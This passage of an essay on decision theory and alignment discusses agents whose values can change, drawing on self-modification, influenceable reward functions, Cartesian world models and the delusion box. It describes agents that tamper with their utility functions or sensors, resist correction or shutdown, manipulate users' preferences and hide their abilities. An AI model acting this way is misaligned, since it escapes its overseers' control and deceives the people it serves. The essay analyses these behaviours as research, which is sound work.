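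Evidentialists and Moran still disagree about some cases. A forum discussion called *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* considers a sadist who feels good whenever they hurt someone but doesn't endorse hurting people and avoids it. An evidentialist can say that the sadist has good reason to distrust this pleasure as evidence about their values, but must allow that the pleasure could be accurate and the sadist's considered judgement wrong, and that enough further pleasure might show this. On Moran's view, a person deciding whether cruelty is worth pursuing doesn't treat their own pleasure in it as data that might settle the question. This seems right about cruelty but less so about taking up the cello, since trying it and noticing what one enjoys is a sensible way to decide.

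Corbi (2007) argues that Moran's distinction keeps part of the Cartesian picture of self-knowledge that Moran wants to replace. Corbi also argues that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between the two attitudes takes place within deliberation. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran acknowledges that others have asked how far reason governs our attitudes and what is wrong with taking a spectator's view of oneself.

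If Moran is even partly right, the robot's 0.6 in the off-switch game also has to be interpreted differently. It is supposed to be the robot's credence that the act has a value the person already knows. But she may form a preference about a holiday only because the robot asks whether to book one. The 0.6 is then a prediction of what she will decide, and the way the robot asks may affect her decision. A modeller could let her deliberation change θ, but that would be a model of goals that change over time.

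### What makes one value of θ the true one?

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, θ describes what the person wants. This could mean either what she wants now or what she would want if she were fully informed and thought clearly. As paul dfr notes, economists often identify welfare with the satisfaction of people's preferences, while philosophers such as Bernard Williams and Richard Brandt appeal to some improved version of those preferences. For the person with the doughnut, the two readings give different values of θ. In a corrupt reward MDP, the modeller writes down the true reward, which in the boat race represents what the designers had in mind.

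Evidentialism can't appeal to a designer or to another person. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He denies that this commits him to objective values. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx considers it a further question whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate.

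This answer explains behaviour well, because Kurt's own model of the world is enough to explain why he distrusts a drug that makes him feel holy. It works less well as an account of learning, because estimates can converge on the right values only if right values exist. Calling a craving for sugar misleading also requires right values. If nothing is holy, no experience can bring Kurt's estimates closer to the truth about holiness, though they may still stabilise.

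Even if there is a true θ, evidence may not identify it. When two values of θ predict the same observations, as with the robot's two possible worlds, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The agent's prior then determines what it pursues. One could insist that a person in this position has a true θ that they can never discover. Moran would presumably say that once a person has considered every reason, they have nothing left to find out and still have to make up their mind.

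## An agent whose goals can change

If deliberation can change what a person wants, the parameter θ that fixes their goals is a variable that their own choices can affect, rather than an unknown constant. A modeller then has to decide whether to judge a choice by the goals the person has when choosing, by the goals they will have afterwards, or by some mixture of the two.

Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* presents the hard case of a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent.

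Parfit thinks that she should refuse. On his view, psychological connectedness is what matters in being the same person, and it comes in degrees and depends on things like shared memories and beliefs. The young socialist and the middle-aged landowner are so weakly connected that they count as different selves, and only the self who received the promise can release her from it.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's own principles to argue against him. If one self can't bind another, the young man had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. The husband has also kept many of his memories, character traits and projects, so he should keep some right to release her. These are good objections to Parfit's explanation, but they don't refute his verdict, since one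 might think the wife should refuse simply because her husband foresaw this request and asked her to ignore it.

### Three ways to value the future

An agent that can rewrite its own program can choose to change its goals, whereas the nobleman foresees a change in his but doesn't choose it. Suppose an agent can either read or play sport, and always does whichever it values more. It values reading at 5 and sport at 1, and a pill would make it value reading at 1 and sport at 9. Should it take the pill?

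Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe three kinds of agent that would answer differently. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. Let u be its present utility function and u′ the one it chooses. Let π be its present policy and π′ the policy that u′ would lead it to follow. If h is the history including the current step, the three kinds of agent value an action as follows:

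- **Hedonistic:** the expectation of u′(h) + γ · V(h), where V judges each later step by the utility function the agent has chosen by then.
- **Ignorant:** the expectation of u(h) + γ · V_π(h), where V_π judges all later steps by u and assumes that the agent will still follow π.
- **Realistic:** the expectation of u(h) + γ · V_π′(h), where V_π′ also judges all later steps by u but takes into account that the agent will follow π′.

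| Agent | What it expects to do after the pill | Value of taking the pill | Value of refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | play sport | 9 | 5 |
| Ignorant | read | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | play sport | 1 | 5 |

Everitt and colleagues describe a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They prove that this replacement is optimal for a hedonistic agent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the maximum possible. The program then has no incentive to play chess well, only to prevent anyone from changing its utility function back.

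An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its utility function, because it expects to go on playing chess as before. It may therefore damage itself by accident. A realistic agent predicts that it would stop trying to win after the change, so it leaves its utility function alone.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, then at every point the agent actually reaches, its current policy will choose an action that is optimal by its original utility function. Suppose a new policy would choose a worse action after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so adopting this policy has a lower expected utility than keeping the old one. An optimal agent therefore doesn't adopt it, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as making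 its program run faster.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and that modifications don't affect the probabilities of its observations. It also assumes that the agent's utility function depends only on its actions in the world and its observations, not on the modifications themselves. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so it doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the chessboard software to make it report a win.

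Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility function, since that is what the realistic value measures. The theorem is more useful for qualifying Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent will protect its goals. They show that this holds only if the agent foresees the effects of changing its goals and judges those effects by its present goals.

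A realistic agent will also resist designers who try to correct a badly chosen utility function. If learning changes its utility function, the agent will want to stop learning. An agent that is unsure about a hidden but fixed θ doesn't have this reason to stop, because learning changes only its estimates of θ.

The young Russian reasons like a realistic agent when he signs the document. He judges the future by his present ideals and foresees that he will act on different ones. But the landowner he becomes can reason the same way from his new goals, and he wants the document revoked. The theorem can't be used to settle which of them is right, because it covers only changes that an agent makes to itself, not those that come with age.

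### When somebody else can change the goals

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that is supposed to serve a person but can also change what that person wants. Their dynamic reward MDP has a set Θ of the person's possible "cognitive states", which include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions affect θ along with the rest of the world:

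T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the next state of the world is s′ and the person's next cognitive state is θ′. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, θ never changes.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Each exposure is worth −100 by his natural goals and +100 by a believer's goals. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 by both. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, while as a believer he wants it always to show them, in both cases even if his beliefs later change. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, because no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could have. Adding θ to the state of the world doesn't help, since somebody still has to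 decide which reward function counts.

The table compares eight ways of deciding by applying each to a policy of exposing Bob three times in a row, starting from his natural state. Doing nothing scores 0 under all eight.

| Objective | Whose goals judge each step | Score for three exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at that step | +100 |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | +300 |
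| Initial reward | the person's at the start | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | those the person would have had without the system | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | not allowed |
| Myopic reward | the person's at that step, with later steps ignored | −100 for the first, so it never starts |
| Privileged reward | one set of goals that the modeller selects | −300 or +300 |
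| ParetoUD | every set of goals the person could have | not allowed |

Maximising real-time reward means making Bob a believer, because two later gains outweigh one early loss. Recommender systems that learn from clicks approximately maximise this reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for deterministic problems with a single, irreversible change of goals. Over a long enough period, the best policy is to cause the change if the average long-run reward is higher after it than it could be without it.

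The final-reward objective is even worse. Under it, the agent gets more reward by exposing Bob even if there is only one step, since Bob judges the exposure after it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. This gives a chatbot an incentive to flatter them or hide information.

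If the system judges everything by a person's initial goals, it can't gain by changing the standard. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his goals, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers by chance. The system may even lead a person away from the goals it serves. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. He then hates the life, with a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

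Derek's case is also a problem for natural shifts reward, since he would have kept the ambition without the assistant. It is a problem for privileged reward too if the modeller selects the ambition as the goal that counts. A more fundamental problem with privileged reward is that selecting any one set of goals assumes an answer to the disputed question.

Myopic reward rules out long campaigns of persuasion, but it also omits delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, brings a higher reward now but makes users trust their recommendations less later, so a system that looked further ahead would avoid it.

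The last two objectives to consider are the cautious ones. Constrained real-time reward forbids any effect on how a person's goals develop, even a good one, and in most of the paper's examples this leaves only doing nothing. ParetoUD is more permissive. It allows a policy π only if every reward function the person could have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ in Θ

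Here EU_θ is the expected total reward according to R_θ. The system must choose an allowed policy such that no other allowed policy scores higher under some reward function and at least as high under all the others. A tutor or a therapy chatbot could therefore change a person in ways that all their possible selves would welcome. But any one of those selves can veto a policy, and natural Bob vetoes every exposure.

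Which actions a self can veto also depends on what counts as inaction. The Russian's young self vetoes revoking the document if inaction means that his wife leaves it in force, but his older self vetoes giving the estates away if inaction means that they stay in the family. Carroll and colleagues assume that the modeller can identify inaction, but acknowledge that this may be hard in practice.

The examples prove that each objective can go wrong, but not that it often does. A more troubling problem is that the model leaves out what makes one change legitimate and another manipulative. Its mathematical structure therefore doesn't determine which objective is right, even when the modeller knows every reward function and how each action would change it. If the system instead introduced Bob to exercise that he now hates and would come to love, and all the numbers stayed the same, many people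 would think that the system should influence him.

### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from his own long struggle to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he values. He proposes that people treat such a choice as a group decision, which the present self makes on behalf of all the person's past, present and future selves. The present self uses its own beliefs but averages the utilities of all the selves:

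V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · Σ α_i · U_i(s)

The first sum is over possible states s, which include how the person's values develop. The second is over the selves i that the person has in s. U_i(s) is how much self i values the way the world is in s, and the weights α_i add up to 1.

If the agent with the pill gives its later self a weight of α, taking the pill is worth 1 × (1 − α) + 9α = 1 + 8α. Refusing is worth 5, so it should take the pill if α is above 1/2. It reaches the same verdict as the realistic agent when α is 0 and the hedonistic agent when α is 1.

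Pettigrew works through a career choice in the same way. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she values at 6 now and would still value at 6 later, or a police officer, which she now values at 2. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more and value the job at 18. She should join only if she gives this future self a weight above 1/4.

These calculations need a common scale for different selves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave the unit of utility open, so halving all the later self's numbers would describe the same preferences. The pill would then give a hedonistic agent 4.5 instead of 9, and the agent would refuse it. Pettigrew compares combining utilities without a common scale to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. The realistic agent doesn't face this problem, because it uses only its present utilities.

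The other difficulty is how to set the weights. Following Parfit, Pettigrew suggests that each self's weight should reflect how closely it is connected to the present self. Shared memories and beliefs strengthen the connection, and so does having benefited from an earlier self's sacrifices. Similar values also strengthen it, which helps explain why people disapprove of someone who "sells out" by adopting whatever values are easiest to satisfy.

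Pettigrew's example of Fernando resembles the Russian nobleman's case, except that there is no wife. Fernando can irrevocably commit 10 per cent of his pension to charity, but he expects that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew's theory gives his future self less weight the further that self's values are from his present ones, so Fernando can still choose charity even if his future preference for the children is strong. If the weight were fixed, a strong enough preference for the children would always outweigh his present preference for charity.

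A person who follows this rule may knowingly choose something they will wish they hadn't. Suppose one menu comes with a pill that makes people love lemon sorbet but love chocolate ice cream even more, and the dessert is sorbet. The other comes with a pill that makes people hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less, and the dessert is ice cream. Anyone who picks the first menu will wish they had ice cream, but the first menu is obviously the better choice. Pettigrew concludes that people should compare how much they would value each outcome if they got it, rather than ask whether they would later prefer the alternative.

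The rule is less helpful to the Russian's wife. As a young socialist, her husband gives little weight to the landowner he will become and signs the document. Unless he later feels indebted to his younger self, the landowner gives that self little weight and asks her to revoke the document. He can follow Pettigrew's advice perfectly at both ages, and she still has to decide which request to honour.

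### Working towards values one doesn't yet have

In all these models, a person has a complete set of goals at every moment. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks this misdescribes aspiration, in which people work at acquiring a value. In *Proleptic Reasons*, she gives the example of a student learning to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet fully see its value, but she knows her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. Callard says the student has a "proleptic" reason to listen. It is based partly on what she cares about now and partly on a value that only the person she is trying to become will fully grasp.

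Callard holds that learning to value something can't be analysed as satisfying values one already has. This conflicts with internalism about reasons, the view that people have reason to do only what they could arrive at by reasoning well from their present desires.

A sceptic might say that an ordinary desire to become a music lover explains why the student signs up for a course. This kind of explanation works well for Pettigrew's character Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does. By his present standards, he has good reason to spend more time with Gail. But Giang already knows which values he wants, whereas the music student has only a rough idea, which she will have to correct as she listens. Even if her initial desire can explain why she signs up, it seems unable to explain these corrections, so Callard's account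 has an advantage here.

A dynamic reward MDP can represent the student's progress only as a move from one θ to another, just as it would if she had taken a pill. Neither reward function represents the first as incomplete. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions assign value to changes from one reward function to another, which would express Giang's wish. De Font-Reaulx's hidden parameter would let the student regard her present estimate of music's value as mistaken, but only if we assume that its value for her was fixed from the beginning.

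### Intentions and policies

The young Russian signed a document because he didn't trust his intention to last. Even so, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that intentions have a role that beliefs and desires don't. Rao and Georgeff (1991) write in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* that Bratman treats intentions as plans an agent is committed to. An intention gives the agent new problems to solve, such as how to carry it out, and rules out conflicting options. Agents need such commitments because they can't weigh every alternative, and the world changes while they deliberate.

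An MDP policy has no separate intention, and an ideal agent with fixed goals could recompute the best policy at each step without finding a reason to deviate. Commitment becomes useful when thinking takes time or effort. Suppose reconsidering a plan lowers reward by 1 and has a 5 per cent chance of revealing an alternative better by 10. The expected gain is only 0.5, so the agent should stick to its plan. A modeller could represent this by storing the current plan in the state and subtracting reward whenever the agent reconsiders. The stored plan would then affect later choices, as Bratman requires, but the agent would keep it only because doing so maximised reward.

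Belief–desire–intention models represent intentions separately from beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff represent each way the world might be as a tree with one past and many possible futures. The agent's belief worlds include every course of action it thinks it can take. Removing the branches it doesn't consider worth pursuing leaves its goal worlds, and then removing those it rejects after deliberation leaves its intention worlds.

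In their example, a politician called Phil can stand for the House of Representatives again, run for the Senate or retire. Retiring appears in his belief worlds but not in his goal worlds. He is sure to keep his House seat, which is worth 200. Running for the Senate is worth 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses, so it is better on average only if his chance of winning is above one half. He can also hold an opinion poll first, and thinks there is a 0.42 probability that it will favour the move. If Phil maximises expected value, he forms a conditional intention to hold the poll, then run for the Senate if voters approve and stay in the House otherwise. If he chooses the option with the best worst case, he intends to stay in the House whatever the poll shows.

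Rao and Georgeff prove that when a decision procedure selects a plan as best, the agent in the matching possible-worlds model intends to keep that plan available. At that point, the intention only records the result of the calculation. It plays a separate role in later decisions, where it rules out options. If Phil already intends to run for the Senate, his next decision tree has no branch for the House. The theorem doesn't cover when he should reconsider, which is where a committed agent would differ from one that optimises afresh at every step.

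Gerardo Simari and Simon Parsons have connected the two approaches more directly by translating intentions into MDP policies and vice versa. If both descriptions prescribe the same actions, behaviour alone can't show whether an agent has intentions in Bratman's sense, because that depends on how the agent arrives at its actions.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses reinforcement learning to challenge Bratman's account of this process. According to the abstract, Bratman claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it makes a person switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The abstract instead defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. An agent that plans this way has to simulate the means to find out how much an end is worth, so it selects both together.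 Forming an intention is then at best simultaneous with planning.

The evidence comes from two-stage tasks in which the first choice affects the probabilities of which options will be available later. People's first choices often reflect both these probabilities and the value of the later options. This is good evidence against a strict division between ends and means. That division is implausible anyway, since people often choose a holiday partly by how easy it is to get there. The tasks are weaker evidence against commitment, because they show that people look ahead before choosing, but not whether they keep to a plan for weeks without simulating everything again.

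The abstract also mentions "options", which in reinforcement learning are sequences of small actions that an agent can select as a unit, such as the arm movements needed to pick up a drink. An agent that selects an option usually follows it until a stopping condition applies, without comparing it with the alternatives at every step. The agent has settled on a course of action and stopped deliberating for a while, which is much of what Bratman meant by having an intention.

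## An agent that models its own senses, memory and actions

An agent that sticks to a plan has to store the plan somewhere, and in an MDP the only place is the environment's state. An MDP also takes the set of actions as given, so it can't represent an agent that is unsure what it can do.

The forum post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* starts from a POMDP, removes the reward function and the discount factor, and adds internal states for the agent. The result is a Cartesian world model, whose name alludes to Descartes' separation of the mind from the physical world. It has seven components:

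- E, the states of the environment;
- O, the observations the agent could receive;
- I, the agent's internal states;
- A, its actions;
- observe, which gives the probability of each observation in each state of the environment;
- orient, which gives the probability of each new internal state, given the observation and the old internal state;
- execute, which gives the probability of each new state of the environment, given the old state and the action.

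Suppose a robot looks after a lawn. At the start of a step, the lawn is dry and the robot's memory records this. The robot decides to water it. The execute function gives the probability that the lawn turns green, observe gives the probability that the robot's camera then shows green, and orient determines what the robot remembers afterwards. The next step begins with the lawn and the memory in their new states. The seven components do not include decide, the rule that takes the robot from an internal state to an action, because the agent uses the model to work out what to do.

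One can turn any POMDP into a Cartesian world model with a utility function. The internal states are the belief states, orient is Bayes' rule, and the utility of taking action a in state e at time t is γᵗ · R(e, a). The Bayesian update also depends on the last action, which isn't an input to orient, so the modeller has to include it in the observation.

The reverse isn't always possible. An ideal POMDP agent has infinitely many possible belief states, while a Cartesian world model may allow only a few internal states. The post calls this difference "basically a technicality", but limiting the number of internal states is useful for describing forgetful agents. The absent-minded driver, for example, is an agent with one internal state.

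### Four things an agent could value

Since a Cartesian world model has no reward function, a modeller can attach utility to any of its four sets.

| Value attaches to | What the lawn robot wants | How it could get this without a healthy lawn |
|---|---|---|
| States of the environment | a healthy lawn | it can't |
| Observations | a green camera image | hang a photograph in front of the camera |
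| Internal states | a memory of a healthy lawn | rewrite its memory |
| Actions | to water | keep watering a flooded lawn |

In the post's other examples, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values the environment, and a video-game player who wants to see a high score values observations. Someone who wants only inner peace values an internal state, and a strict deontologist, who thinks certain acts are right whatever their results, values actions. A utility function can also combine several of these. People with weak wills may pursue goals in the world in some moods and act out of habit in others, so their utility depends on the environment, their internal state and their actions.

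Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) tests whether people value the environment or only their observations. The machine can give people any experience they choose, such as writing a great novel, and they believe it is real while they are inside. Nozick thought people had good reason to refuse, because they want to write the novel, not just have the experience of writing it. In the post's terms, people who would enter the machine value observations.

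However, the machine doesn't separate observations from internal states. It stimulates the brain to produce thoughts and feelings as well as sights and sounds, so someone who only wanted to feel content would also enter. The post separates the two by the shortcut an agent could take. An agent that values observations could build itself a virtual reality, while one that values internal states could put wires in its brain.

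Refusing the machine doesn't prove what a person values either. The post describes Alice, who won't enter a perfect simulation. She may value the real world, or she may value only her observations and intensely dislike the observation of entering a simulation. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but the post calls the second less natural because it needs a special exception for one observation.

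They think behaviour can sometimes rule out a type of value. For example, if the whole environment is a single switch and an optimal agent keeps flipping it, they conclude that the agent doesn't value only the environment. But their utility functions can depend on time, so an agent that values only the environment would also keep flipping the switch if it wanted it on at odd steps and off at even steps.

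### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described what is in effect a formal version of the experience machine. They put a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent:

o = d(oₑ)

Here oₑ is the observation the environment sends, o is the observation the agent receives, and d is a function the agent writes as part of its action. At first, d leaves the observation unchanged. In a later version, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), d is part of the environment's state, and the agent changes d through ordinary actions such as tampering with a sensor.

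Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent:

- A reward-seeking agent reads its reward, a number from 0 to 1, from its observations. It sets the box to show 1 at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and more if this happens sooner. It has the box show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation. It has the box show something easy to predict.
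- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can. A program it wrote itself can't teach it about the environment outside the box, so it avoids using the box all the time.

The agents don't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. Let p be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward the reward-seeking agent expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p · r + (1 − p), which assumes the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once p is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is 2/3 if r is 0.5. The goal-seeking agent needs less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the box can fake success in one step and real success takes five, it uses the box once p is above 1/16.

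Bill Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau also avoid calling them proofs. Ring and Orseau's argument about knowledge covers only an agent that already knows the true environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a human drug user, but this agent can fake its reward without changing its other observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to the world. Ring and Orseau think this is more like what happens to people. If the environment can also rewrite the agent's program, the reward-seeking agent comes to behave as if its only aim were to survive.

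All four agents calculate their utility from what they have observed and done, so none of them values the environment directly. Yet the knowledge-seeking agent mostly stays out of the box. Valuing observations is therefore not enough to make an agent deceive itself, because it also matters whether the agent could produce the observations it values.

Hibbard's solution is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the environment instead of from its observations. The lawn robot would then gain nothing from the photograph, because it would know that the lawn behind it was still brown. This requires an accurate model, but as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out, an agent with an inaccurate model has more basic problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

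### Choosing a function instead of an action

The authors of the Cartesian model also consider adding decide, the agent's own decision function, as an eighth component. The agent can then assign a utility to the whole model, including itself, and look for the best function:

decide* = the function that maximises U(C + decide)

Here C is the original seven-part model. In internal state i, the agent takes the action decide*(i). With two actions and ten internal states, it chooses from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic functions.

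Suppose an agent wants a human overseer's approval. If it chooses the action that will get the most approval, it has a reason to manipulate the overseer, for example by persuading them that it is conscious and deserves a reward. If it instead chooses the function that the overseer would most approve of, openly manipulative functions will get little approval. But a function can look safe without being safe, so this solves only part of the problem.

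An agent that chooses its decision function needn't behave differently from one that chooses actions. The paper shows that for any agent with preferences about its own decision function, there is an ordinary agent with the same behaviour. The ordinary agent ignores the future and gets a utility of 1 for taking the action decide*(i) in each internal state i, and 0 for any other, where decide* is the function the first agent chooses. Choosing a function could make a difference if the environment responds to the function itself, as in Newcomb's problem, but the eight-part model leaves out such effects. The paper describes including them as an open problem.

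Another problem they list arises when an agent is meant to answer questions as an ideal adviser would. Its score has to be averaged over the questions people ask, but people ask harder questions of an agent that seems more capable. If it gets 99 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones right, and half the questions are hard, it averages 79.5 per cent. It could average 99 per cent by hiding its abilities so that people ask only easy questions.

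Training is also difficult, because rewarding an agent for good behaviour doesn't determine what it will come to value. A lawn robot that gets a reward whenever its camera shows green might come to value either a green lawn or a green camera image. The authors also suspect that safe agents would have to care only about the near future, since an agent that wants approval later has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

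The most basic problem is that the boundary between agent and environment is only a way of describing the world. It is unclear what an agent would do if it discovered this. People went on acting after they learned they were made of atoms, which is somewhat reassuring. But if an agent came to see itself as the whole universe, its preferences about its own decision function would become preferences about the environment, and any safety gained from choosing functions would be lost.

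### Memory outside the agent

Memory is especially hard to place on one side of the boundary. Martin and his co-authors define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. In their example, Alice marks her place in a book by folding the corner of a page. When she later sees the folded page, she knows she must have seen it unfolded earlier.

They prove that one can remove at least one observation from any history that contains an artifact without losing information about what the agent will observe next. Once the history includes the folded page, for example, it doesn't need to include the unfolded one. The proof assumes that the artifact also reveals when the earlier observation happened, which the definition doesn't require. The definition is also broad enough to include things few people would call memories. If someone can reach the kitchen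 only through the hall, for instance, seeing the kitchen is an artifact of seeing the hall.

The grid world in their experiments has 13 × 13 cells, each with a faint pattern of its own. The learner gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, and then starts again from the same cell. It chooses actions using only what it currently sees, at most the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. Martin and his co-authors measure its memory capacity by the number of adjustable weights for each action. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs for a simple linear learner.

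| What the learner can see | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| The shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| A path that turns away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| A random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
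| Its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

In the experiments, a learner counts as having externalised memory if it does at least as well with an artifact as a larger learner of the same design does without one. With the shortest path visible, the learner with 16 weights did about as well as the one with 400 weights and no path. The effect was smaller for neural networks. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer scored 4,313 with the shortest path visible, while a network with 32 units per layer scored 4,179 without it.

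These results clearly show that a visible path can replace a lot of internal capacity, but they don't show that the path is a memory. The shortest path was there from the start, and it shows the learner where to go rather than recording where it has been. Random paths and landmarks also helped, perhaps because they made places easier to tell apart. The world without a path also contains artifacts, since seeing any other cell the learner can recognise guarantees that it has seen the starting cell.

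The fading trail is a better test because the learner makes it by moving around, but the evidence from it is weak. Only the learner with 256 weights passed, by beating a learner with 400 weights and no trail. That larger learner had done worse than one with 256 weights and no trail.

Martin and his co-authors also argue that their artifacts meet philosophers' criteria for external memory. One criterion is that memories can change, which the fixed paths can't. They suggest that this criterion may need revising, but one could conclude instead that fixed paths aren't memories.

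A Cartesian world model needs no changes to represent a trail, because execute can leave the trail on the ground and observe can make it visible. It is less clear that everything an agent remembers belongs in I. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents in which a language model produces plans and instructions, while separate software stores the memory and carries out the actions.

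### Can an agent be unsure what it can do?

The set of actions raises a similar difficulty. Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* discusses Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient and the other would kill him. Jill doesn't know which is which, so she should give drug A. If "cure the patient" were on her list of actions, it would look like the best choice. She can cure him, since one of the drugs would do it, but she doesn't know how. A list of actions should therefore include only options that the agent knows how to choose.

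Even "give drug A" may not qualify. If someone has secretly replaced drug A with drug C, Jill can't give drug A, though she thinks she can. One could describe her option as giving whatever is in the package, but the package might be empty, or she might have a seizure before she opens it. This suggests that, strictly speaking, people choose only what to try, or what to "will", as Schwarz puts it. He then asks how they could be certain even of that.

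His answer comes from thinking about how to design a robot. The designer gives it basic commands, X₁, X₂ and so on, and information about their likely effects. X₂ usually raises the left arm, but if a wall is in the way, it presses the arm against the wall. Suppose raising the arm is worth 5, pressing against the wall is worth −2, and the probability of a wall is 0.1. The expected value of X₂ is then 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.3. The robot is unsure whether it can raise its arm, but it is sure that it can choose X₂.

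An MDP or POMDP can therefore represent most uncertainty about abilities if the modeller defines actions as commands instead of achievements. The robot can learn what its commands do by trial and error and generalise from the results. If it has lifted both lighter and heavier weights, it can be confident of lifting 18 kilograms. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study a modified-action MDP, where the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. They find that some learning algorithms ignore such changes, while others try to avoid those that lower their reward.

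The robot might also doubt whether it can choose X₂, for example because it suspects that a demon is watching it deliberate and will stop it from choosing X₂. It might then consider trying to choose X₂, but the demon could prevent that too, so the same doubt would arise about trying. Schwarz concludes that the robot has little use for such doubts, so its designer can make it certain, without evidence, that all its commands are available.

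The designer can also leave out what causes the robot to choose a command. Schwarz imagines Jack, who can take a bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but this is no reason to hire it, because hiring it would not make him rich. An MDP avoids this mistake because its transition function covers only the effects of actions, not their causes. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) also starts from an agent that can freely choose from a set of actions, and studies how that set changes at different levels of description.

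Schwarz regards these free choices as useful fictions. X₂ doesn't refer to any real event, not even the electrical signal to the arm, because a low battery could block that signal after the robot has chosen X₂. He suspects that the only correct alternative is a model that describes the agent as a physical system. That model would be much harder to use, and it is unclear how anyone could deliberate with it.

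## An agent that must predict itself: AIXI and its successors

An agent that models itself as a physical system has to predict its own actions, because they are events in the world it models. AIXI, the best-known ideal agent in the theory of AI, does not predict its own actions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer program can describe. Researchers have since tried to change AIXI so that its model of the world includes the agent itself.

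### An agent outside its world

AIXI sends out actions and receives percepts, each of which is an observation together with a reward. Its hypotheses are all the programs that turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of percepts. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. At step k, AIXI chooses the action

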